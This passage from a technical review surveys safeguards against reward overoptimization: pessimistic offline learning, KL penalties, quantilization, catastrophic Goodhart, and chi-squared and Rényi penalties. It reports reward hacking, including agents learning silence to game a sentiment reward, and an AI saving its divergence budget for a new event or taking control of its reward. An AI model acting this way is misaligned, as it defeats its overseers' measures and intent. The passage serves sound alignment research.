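Here φ<sub>π</sub> is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, θ̂ is the vector of best-fitting weights, and *f* sets the size of the region. The matrix Σ measures how much the compared responses differed in each feature, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation well defined. The vector *v* is a reference point.

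If the comparisons cover the features of the best policy, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four actions in which an agent that maximizes the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has, while the pessimistic agent's loss shrinks towards zero. This example shows that maximizing a well-fitted reward can fail, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

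The reference point *v* affects the size of the penalty. Suppose one response has features (1, 1) and the other has (1, 0), so comparing them reveals nothing about the first weight. If *v* is zero, the unknown first weight can make the penalty on both responses very large. If *v* is (1, 0), the first feature cancels and the penalty stays small. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly found in experiments that average training behaviour worked best as the reference point in Lavaland.

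More recent work reduces what developers need to know about the source of their data. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its guarantees require data that cover every policy it might choose, because an overrated response anywhere can mislead it. Earlier pessimistic versions needed coverage of only one good policy, but developers had to know how likely the original source was to produce each response, or have a policy that the source covered well. They often lack this information when the responses come from another company's model. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, remove that requirement. They train several policies on separate parts of the data, and favour a response only as much as the policy that favours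 it least. Their proof covers finite sets of prompts and responses. In experiments on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, the method improved on ordinary DPO. When the policies disagree strongly about a prompt, which indicates uncertainty, the exact version of the method has to draw many candidates before it accepts one, so it answers more slowly.

### Unprecedented events

Count-based penalties help little in a complex world, where an agent rarely encounters exactly the same state twice. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that uses a large collection of world-models instead of counts. Each model predicts the observations and rewards that follow from any history of actions, and the agent updates each model's probability by Bayes' rule. At every step, the agent takes the most probable models until their combined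 probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the policy whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest. Raising β adds less probable models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

An agent like this would rarely explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a human. The agent is more likely to defer to the mentor when the mentor might earn much more than the agent's own pessimistic estimate, and it always defers when that estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero.

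Their main safety result concerns an event *E* that has never happened. Let μ be the true world-model. The proof uses a second model, μ<sub>E</sub>, which agrees with μ until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before *E* can distinguish the two models, so experience never makes μ<sub>E</sub> less probable relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the agent always includes μ<sub>E</sub> among the models it considers. Any action that causes *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. In symbols, with *w*(μ<sub>E</sub>) for the probability the agent initially assigned to μ<sub>E</sub>,

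$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Nobody has to describe *E* to the agent or even recognize it as a danger. But the threshold must be very high. If *w*(μ<sub>E</sub>) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to consider models covering all but one hundred-millionth of its total probability. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long period under the mentor's control could raise the probability of the true model beforehand, which would lower the required threshold.

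Almost anything an agent does is unprecedented under some description, if only because nobody has acted at that exact moment before. The guarantee applies to one event at a time, and for a given β it protects only against events whose world-model has enough initial probability. In practice, these tend to be events with simple descriptions, and "a person enters a state of happiness that never ends" might well be simple enough.

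The proof does not require *E* to be bad, so the limit it places on the agent would apply to the first case of permanent bliss just as it would to a new kind of catastrophe. The mentor may still cause the event, and the limit no longer applies once that has happened. This gives people a way to approve something new, but the agent asks the mentor less and less often as it learns.

The agent is conservative about unprecedented events but can improve on its mentor in familiar ones. In one example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward of tails. The pessimistic agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time at any setting of β, since neither choice is new. Nobody can run the agent in full, because tracking so many world-models is computationally intractable unless they are very simple. The guarantee about matching the mentor also includes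 no time limit.

### MOReL, MOPO and conservative Q-learning

Three algorithms from 2020 implement pessimism in ways that work with neural networks. MOReL learns a model of the environment from the record and trains the agent inside that model. If a simulated run reaches a situation where the model is estimated to be unreliable, MOReL ends the run with a low reward. MOPO also trains the agent inside a learned model, but it subtracts a penalty from each reward based on the model's estimated error, so the agent may still enter situations where the model could be wrong if the expected gain is large enough. Conservative Q-learning doesn't need a model of the environment. As it learns the value of each action, it lowers its estimates for actions that the record does not support.

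MOReL would exclude a promising but unfamiliar state if its unfamiliarity exceeded a fixed threshold, while MOPO would subtract a penalty from its reward. Conservative Q-learning relies on training to keep the state's value low, but in a later experiment this was less dependable than algorithms with provable pessimism.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) ran that experiment in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* to test how much the reward matters to a pessimistic agent. They made three versions of standard datasets, replacing every true reward with zero in the first, a random number between 0 and 1 in the second, and its own negative in the third. They used five algorithms to train about 16,000 agents on 15 datasets of simulated robots that hop, walk or run, and on 15 tasks for a simulated robot arm.

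The hopper task is to make a one-legged robot move forward quickly without falling. Agents trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that produced the data, and better than agents trained to imitate the data. Some outperformed agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

Li and colleagues trace this behaviour to how the recordings ended. A recording stopped when the robot fell, so the data didn't cover what happens after a fall, and a pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to anything the data don't cover. The agent avoids that low value by staying upright. In most of the hopper datasets, longer recordings also had higher true scores, so an agent that merely kept going did well.

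They show the same effect in a gridworld with a key worth +1 and lava worth −1. A recording ended as soon as the agent touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic agent found the key under all three kinds of wrong reward, but an agent that imitated the recordings failed. Unlike the robot in Lavaland, the pessimistic agent had data about lava, and it avoided lava because the recordings that ended there were short.

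The general result is that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were maximizing the reward it was given under a rule to stay within what the data cover. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. It produces good behaviour from bad rewards only if the policies that obey the rule happen to be good, a condition they call positive data bias.

The failures fit this explanation. In the running task, every recording lasted 1,000 steps, so lasting longer gave no advantage. Outside the expert recordings, agents with wrong rewards usually did no better than the policy that had produced the data or agents that imitated it. On one dataset for this task, which included runs with scores from near 0 to near 100, performance fell as the rewards became less accurate. Datasets with more varied behaviour also made agents more dependent on a correct reward, because there were more ways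 to stay within the data. Conservative Q-learning with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the walking task, except on expert recordings.

The robot-arm tasks were a harder test. Each dataset had 10 recordings of a scripted policy and 100 of the same policy with random noise. Under random or negated rewards, failed attempts generally had higher total reward than successes because they lasted longer. In most tasks, the two provably pessimistic algorithms still succeeded about as often as imitators, or more often.

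Li and colleagues also tried using the instinct to make agents safer. They deleted every step with a safety cost from the data for a set of benchmark tasks, then ran the two provably pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The agents performed about as well as the best specialized safe-learning algorithm for each task and usually incurred low safety costs, except in tasks involving circular motion.

These results suggest that a sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid permanent bliss if it lay outside the data, whatever reward the model predicted for it. Overrating bliss would therefore do little harm, but the agent would avoid it even if the high rating were correct. Pessimism also depends on the quality of the data. Li and colleagues warn that if the recorded behaviour runs against what users want, even a correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

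### When pessimism rejects every answer

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) constructs a problem that some learners can solve but pessimistic ones cannot. A language model offers several candidate responses to a prompt, each good or bad, and the learner must return a good one. The learner has seen earlier prompts with their responses marked. It can also assume that a large enough set of candidates will almost always contain a good response.

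In the construction, every prompt has the same two possible answers, A and B. For all prompts except one, A is good and B may be either good or bad. For the exceptional prompt, B is good and A may be either. The learner does not know which prompt is exceptional, and there are infinitely many prompts. Faced with a new one, it has to allow for these two cases, among others:

| What may be true of the new prompt | A | B |
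|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, and B is bad | 1 | 0 |
| Exceptional, and A is bad | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 |

Pointwise pessimism gives each answer the lowest score that any reward function fitting the data would give it. Both answers score zero, so the scores give no reason to return either one. Yet choosing A on every new prompt is nearly always right. If the exceptional prompt is common, it will appear in training, and if it is rare, a mistake on it does little harm.

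The pessimist fails because it evaluates each answer separately. No reward function in the problem makes both answers bad, but taking the two minimums combines the bad case for A with the bad case for B. The per-step rule in Lavaland also combined penalties from different reward functions, but there it made the robot safer because the robot could take a dirt path instead.

Hanneke and colleagues' own method learns which of two responses is better from pairs in which exactly one is good. It then runs a tournament among the candidate responses and returns the one with the most wins. If it correctly judges every pair of one good and one bad response, each good response beats all the bad ones, while a bad response can beat only other bad ones and so has fewer wins.

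Pessimism does solve another of their problems, in which the responses to each prompt have a known order and all those up to some unknown cutoff are good. Training reveals nothing about the cutoff for a new prompt. A learner that labels every response good or bad in advance can be wrong half the time on the two responses either side of the cutoff. A pessimist that waits to see the candidates picks the earliest in the order, which must be good if any of them is. If greater intensity could only make happiness riskier, a pessimist choosing among intensities would pick the mildest for the same reason.

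The failure is real, but it depends on a strict form of pessimism and on the rule that returning nothing counts as an error. Cohen and Hutter's agent leaves out the least probable world-models. If it assigned a very low probability to the new prompt being exceptional, it could ignore that case and choose A. An agent with an acceptable default can also decline both answers with little loss. With permanent bliss, the default is to leave people as they are. If some plausible reward functions made withholding bliss a grave harm while others made imposing it a grave harm, an agent that judged each option by its lowest reward across those functions would reject both and need another way to choose.

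### States with no data at all

The penalty 10/√*n* is undefined when *n* is zero, so a proof needs a separate rule for states that never appear in the record. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) includes an algorithm that gives a state-action pair with no entries the same penalty as a pair with one entry, which would be 10 points in the worked example.

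Jin and colleagues' linear method gives a stricter result. If an action's features have nothing in common with any feature combination in the data, its estimated value is zero before the penalty. The penalty makes the estimate negative, and the algorithm then raises it back to zero. Since they assume that no reward is below zero, the unknown action gets the lowest possible value. The agent therefore prefers any familiar action with a positive score, even a score of 0.01.

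Cohen and Hutter get the same ordering by assuming that every reward the agent actually receives exceeds some small positive number. The zero reward that μ<sub>E</sub> predicts after an unprecedented event is therefore lower than any reward the agent will ever receive.

Zhu and colleagues instead limit the total size of the reward weights. If no comparison ever involved permanence, its weight could lie anywhere within that limit, and the method uses a value near the bottom of that range. With their recommended λ, the penalty stays about the same size however many comparisons people make of other things, so a million more judgements about ordinary pleasures would not make permanent bliss more acceptable.

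In each case, unseen states score low because of a limit that the researchers chose in advance. The theorems would still hold if most unseen states were wonderful, because they compare the agent with policies that the data cover.

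## Proofs and a test of staying close to a reference policy

Regularization toward a reference policy penalizes departures from trusted behaviour but, unlike pessimism, does not change the scores of unfamiliar options. For a language model, the reference policy is usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most systems that learn from human feedback use a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to that copy. The penalty for a behaviour depends on how unlikely it was under the reference policy, not on how much evidence the reward model has about it.

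### The price of unusual behaviour

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the reference policy gives response $y$ to some prompt, and $\pi(y)$ the probability under the new policy. The KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The logarithm is about 0.7 for a response that has become twice as likely and 13.8 for one that has become a million times as likely. The divergence averages these logarithms over the responses the new policy produces. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

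$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ is the reward the AI must gain to justify one nat of divergence.

To find the best policy, we can treat each probability as a separate variable and add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps their sum at 1. A small increase in $\pi(y)$ then changes the objective at the rate $r(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta - \lambda$. At the optimum this rate is zero for every response, because otherwise the AI could gain by moving probability from one response to another. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

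$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses:

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | β = 4 | β = 2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 90% | 84.5% | 75.4% | 0.2% |
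| Better | 2 | 10% | 15.5% | 22.8% | 0.2% |
| Bizarre | 20 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.8% | 99.7% |

With the penalty, a response that is rarer than another under the reference policy needs a higher reward to become equally likely. If it is a million times rarer, its reward must be higher by 13.8 × β. The bizarre response's reward of 20 is too low when β is 4, but easily high enough when β is 1. The calculation is the same whether that reward is a mistake or a correct judgement about something wonderful.

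A KL penalty completely rules out only responses that have zero probability under the reference policy, since zero times any exponential is still zero. A language model gives almost every string of words some probability, so the penalty rules out hardly anything it could write.

Adding a constant to every reward multiplies the numerator and $Z$ by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change. A KL penalty therefore avoids the problem that worst-case planners have with the zero point of the reward. One must choose a reference policy instead of a reference point, and that choice matters at least as much.

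### Quantilization

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way of staying close to trusted behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. A maximizer would choose the most profitable plan even if it caused a crash, while a quantilizer would pick at random from the better plans that a trusted trader might have chosen.

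The forum post *when to use quantilization* defines a *q*-quantilizer as an agent that ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility and returns a random one from the top fraction *q*. With *q* at 1%, this is like collecting 100 typical human plans and carrying out roughly the best of them. Actions in the top fraction become 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the rest never happen. No action's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/*q*, so for any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative,

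$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

Suppose one in a million human trading plans causes a crash that does $10 billion of harm. A policy that imitates the human traders does $10,000 of expected harm per plan, and a 1% quantilizer does at most $1 million. This limit holds however profitable a crash looks, and nobody has to list crashes as something to avoid. The limit is useful only if the trusted policy rarely causes the harms that the reward leaves out. *When to use quantilization* argues that this is a reasonable requirement, because teachers may forget some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

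The same limit applies to benefits. If humans would choose a wonderful plan one time in a million, a 1% quantilizer chooses it at most one time in 10,000. The designer also has to apply the method to whole plans, because an agent that quantilizes each of ten successive decisions at 10% can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it would be for humans. The bound on harm then gives very little protection.

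A KL budget limits the probability of a rare event less strictly than quantilization does. A *q*-quantilizer's divergence from its reference distribution is ln(1/*q*), which is 1 nat when *q* is about 37%, and at that setting a one-in-a-million event can become at most 2.7 times as likely. Another policy with the same divergence could raise the event's probability to about 9.5%, because KL divergence limits only the average log ratio between the two policies' probabilities, and the ratio for a single event can be far above the average. Best-of-*n* sampling is closer to quantilization in this respect. If one sample from the reference policy is harmful with probability *p*, the selected response is harmful with probability at most *np*, because the chance that any of the *n* samples is harmful is at most *np*.

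### Errors with heavy tails

The damage a rare event can do under a KL penalty depends on how wrong the reward can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error and examines how often the reference policy produces very large errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

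A distribution has a light tail if the probability of exceeding a value *t* shrinks at least as fast as some exponential of *t*. Heights and measurement errors usually have light tails. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A single extreme value can then make up most of a large total.

The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the reference policy almost all the time but earns a reward above *t* with probability 10/*t*. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, whatever the value of *t*. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy depends on how rarely the reference policy earns such rewards. The table compares a heavy tail, in which the reference policy earns them with probability 1/*t*³, with a light tail, in which that probability is *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>.

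| Threshold *t* | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy gets the same gain with a KL divergence that falls towards zero, by earning ever larger rewards ever more rarely. The same argument works for any gain, not just 10, so Kwa and colleagues can prove that for any heavy-tailed reward there is a policy with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as small as you like. The formula for $\pi^*$ leads to the same conclusion, because a heavy tail makes the exponential's contribution to $Z$ infinite for every value of β. No optimal policy then exists, however large the penalty.

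The gain in proxy reward can consist entirely of error. If true utility has a light tail, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference policy has almost the same average utility. So if the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, the proxy reward can grow without limit while average utility stays about the same as under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They extend the proof to language models, which choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by showing that some set of token probabilities produces exactly the required mixture of whole responses.

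The result is much better when the error has light tails and is independent of the utility, and utility has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that true utility then rises without limit as the penalty is relaxed. For example, if utility and error are independent normal variables with the same spread, a response with an extremely high total of the two gets, on average, half of that total from utility, so selecting for the total also selects for utility. With a heavy-tailed error, nearly all of an extreme total comes from the error.

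Independence is a strong assumption, and assuming only that the proxy is unbiased is not enough. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, utility follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right about responses whose utility is below −1 or above 1, but its error for the rest has a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of utility. A proxy score of 10 is still far more likely to come from a middling response with a huge error than from a response whose utility is 10, and as the required score rises, the average utility of the selected responses approaches zero. Based on their measurements of real reward models, Kwa and colleagues think some dependence of this kind explains why overoptimization occurs in practice.

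The researchers tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. Rewards for random strings of tokens looked roughly normally distributed with the smaller model, but the results for Starling were ambiguous. In a more realistic test, Starling scored 16,000 pieces of text written by a chat model, and the rewards looked light-tailed. Random samples rarely reach the end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the chat model. But the chat model was so unlikely to write it that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

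This is somewhat reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny part of a space of more than 10<sup>2000</sup> strings. They also measured rewards rather than errors, which nobody can observe directly. Even with heavy-tailed errors, training might not find the policies in the proof, which are only one family of policies with high reward. Kwa and colleagues still expect problems if developers hold the divergence at a fixed value, because once the AI gets a large reward from exploiting errors, it loses little by letting the quality of its other responses decline.

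Developers can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by clipping the reward to a fixed range, but this creates a different error if true values are heavy-tailed. A trading program with clipped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below the range. Similarly, if permanent bliss were worth far more than anything in the data, the clipped reward would not reflect that.

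### Simple behaviour in unprecedented situations

A KL penalty also relies on the reference policy being trustworthy, and in practice that policy is a learned imitation of human behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an AI can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the humans. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button and the imitator presses it one time in a thousand. The imitator is an excellent model of the person by the usual measure. An AI that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never does.

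The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so shorter programs count for more. The imitator predicts the weighted average of all the programs' predictions, and programs that predict badly lose weight.

Let *E* be an event that has never happened. For each program that describes the trusted humans, there is a longer program that makes the same predictions until *E* happens and then predicts that the humans will act to maximize the AI's proxy reward. The extra instructions must describe *E*, the reward and a method of searching for a good policy. If they take Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the original. No observation before *E* can change this ratio,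 because both programs make the same predictions until then.

When *E* happens, the longer programs therefore still hold at least a 2<sup>−Δ</sup> share of the total weight. Every course of action that a reward-maximizing policy might take is at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times as likely under the imitator as under that policy. The logarithm of the probability ratio, and hence the KL divergence, is therefore at most Δ × ln 2. If the instructions take 100 bits, the AI can pursue near-maximal reward for the rest of its existence with a total KL divergence of at most about 69 nats. A designer who allowed an average of 0.1 nats per word would permit that much divergence within 700 words.

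Cohen and colleagues point out that the AI can also save its divergence budget. The budget limits total divergence over time, and the AI uses none of it while it behaves exactly like the imitator, so it can wait to diverge until a simple event happens for the first time. More training data helps only by leaving fewer such events. The complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows over time, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

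Almost the same construction made Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoid causing *E*. Here, the model that changes its prediction after *E* makes the agent less cautious, because the imitator averages over its models instead of using the worst one. An unlikely model that permits an action raises the average a little, and the optimizer can exploit that increase.

Cohen and colleagues base the claim that maximizing the reward is bad on earlier arguments, not on the theorem. One is that a capable AI could secure the highest reward by taking control of how people provide it. If the reward model were right about a new situation, it would be good that the KL penalty let the AI act on the model's prediction. The day an AI first became able to produce permanent bliss might well count as a simple unprecedented event, and the penalty would then offer little protection against a reward model that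 overrated bliss.

### A teacher that stopped talking

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on a language model. They set up a written conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, a base model not trained to follow instructions, wrote the student's lines. A second copy served as the reference policy for the agent that wrote the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

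The experimenters first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty on each token, but had trouble choosing its strength. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then built a policy network that could not exceed a fixed total divergence for each conversation. Three runs had a limit of 20 nats and four had a limit of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

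The agents learned to say nothing rather than to be encouraging. The student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Starting this pattern used much of the budget in the first few turns, but once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of it. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and therefore more reward. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small for that change, and it only partly succeeded in keeping the student quiet.

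GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, judged pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that Mixtral would do in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral's imitation of humans but moved more than 10 nats from how humans actually behave.

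They also retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total budget, which halves the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. A small divergence per token therefore does not guarantee ordinary behaviour in a long interaction.

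The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent steering an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, while incurring a small, mostly one-off penalty. Silence is simple, but not because it maximizes reward, so the experiment does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple in general. The outcome was also merely unhelpful. A reward for cheerful replies is a poor measure of good teaching in any case, and all the judgments came from one dated model.

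### Reference policies that are too sure

A learned reference policy can also be too restrictive in unfamiliar states. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to walk and handle objects while keeping them close to a neural network that imitated expert behaviour. The network predicted each movement as an average with a margin of uncertainty. This margin should have widened away from the expert's examples, but it shrank almost to zero.

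For normal distributions with the same spread σ, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their averages divided by 2σ². If the robot's intended movement differs from the imitator's guess by 1 unit, the divergence is 0.5 nats when σ is 1 and 5,000 nats when σ is 0.01. When σ is that small, the penalty forces the robot to follow the imitator's guess even where that guess has no support, and training becomes slow and unstable.

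Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. This weakened the penalty in unfamiliar states, and the robots learned much better. It worked because the robots could try actions and receive the real reward. If the reward in unfamiliar states comes from an untested reward model, weakening the penalty there reduces protection where the model is most likely to be wrong. A KL penalty can be too weak or too strong in a new state, depending on how the reference policy extrapolates.

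### An imitator that takes the lowest probability

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average over models with a minimum, using an imitator from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. It ranks its models of the trusted person from most to least probable. It keeps each model whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it. Suppose three equally probable models remain:

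| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reply | 90% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Less common reply | 10% | 15% | 15% | 13.3% | 10% |
| Something new | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1.7% | 0% |

An AI that stays close to the average can always do the new thing, at a divergence of about 4.1 nats. The divergence from the lowest values would be infinite, so an AI that stays close to those can never do it. The lowest values add up to only 90%, and the imitator asks a human what to do in the remaining 10% of cases.

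If α is small enough, the correct model of the trusted person probably never drops out of the set. To be 99% sure of this when the correct model starts with a probability of one in a million, α must be below one in a hundred million. While the correct model remains in the set, the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to an action can't exceed the probability that the person would take it. Lowering the reference probabilities can only increase the KL divergence, so any policy within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. The AI therefore won't do anything the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

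The method needs human help for as long as the models disagree. In the extreme case, where every action is given probability zero by at least one model, the AI cannot act on its own at all. The probability of asking for help falls towards zero over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes is finite, but this still allows many requests. A probability that fell as 1/√*t* would satisfy the condition and produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

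Nobody can yet run the imitator on a realistic problem, because it considers the same unmanageable collection of programs as Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, since it might leave out the model that matters. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could prevent an AI from reaching its full ability. Some of the models would presumably predict that a trusted person would never impose permanent bliss on anyone, so the AI would leave the decision to people.

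### Penalties that grow faster

A different response to catastrophic Goodhart keeps the ordinary reference policy and changes the measure of distance. The chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratio itself where the KL divergence uses its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1$$

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives formulas for estimating both penalties from a language model's sampled responses. For a response that has become ten times as likely, the chi-squared formula gives 8.1 and the KL formula gives 1.4, and for one a thousand times as likely, they give 998 and 5.9. In the earlier table of heavy-tailed rewards, the policies' KL divergence fell almost to zero as the threshold rose from 100 to a million, but their chi-squared divergence would rise from about 10,000 to 100 million. Measured by chi-squared divergence, a policy that occasionally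 exploits an enormous error would no longer look close to the reference policy.

A chi-squared penalty is also a kind of pessimism. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a reward model $\hat r$ with true reward $r$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat r - r| \;\le\; \sqrt{\left(1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\right)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\,(\hat r - r)^2}$$

If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is 0.1, its average error on the responses of a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 99 is at most 1. Limiting the divergence therefore limits how wrong the reward model can be, if its errors under the reference policy are small. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses this kind of argument to justify a training method that combines chi-squared and KL penalties, and shows that the method is much less sensitive to overoptimization when the training data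 come from another policy.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, answer Kwa and colleagues directly. They use the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α. An order of 1 gives the KL divergence, an order of 2 gives the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and an infinite order gives the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. For orders above 1, the best policy within a fixed budget usually has the form

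$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\max\left(r(y)-t,\,0\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

with the threshold *t* set so that the policy uses exactly its budget. Responses with rewards below *t* disappear. Suppose two responses exceed the threshold by 10 and 20. At order 2, the better response's probability grows by twice as large a factor as the other's. With a KL penalty and β at 1, it grows by a factor about 22,000 times as large. At infinite order the exponent becomes zero, all responses above the threshold grow by the same factor, and the policy is a quantilizer.

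Zhang and colleagues prove that with an order above 1 and a fixed budget, the proxy reward can rise only by a limited amount. The proof covers many heavy-tailed rewards, though not those as heavy as the 1/*t*³ example. They obtain a similar limit for best-of-*n* sampling. Both limits rule out the runaway proxy scores of catastrophic Goodhart but do not show that the true reward improves.

In their experiments, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewards from a small reward model and used a larger reward model to represent the true reward, people's real preferences. Since ordinary reward models appeared light-tailed, they made the tails heavier by raising rewards to powers of up to 10, which keeps the ranking of responses the same. Under a KL penalty, a higher proxy reward no longer reliably meant a higher score from the larger model. The two agreed better with higher orders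 of the Rényi divergence, both here and in tests where strings of tokens exploited weaknesses in the reward model. These results show what would happen if errors were heavy-tailed, but not how often they are.

Some alternatives to the KL divergence are no safer. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) develops a common theory for a broad class of divergences. One of these, total variation distance, measures how much probability moved but not how unlikely the new behaviour was. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the proxy reward. With a limit of 1%, an AI could take the highest-scoring action 1% of the time even if the reference policy imitated the trusted person perfectly and that person would never take it.

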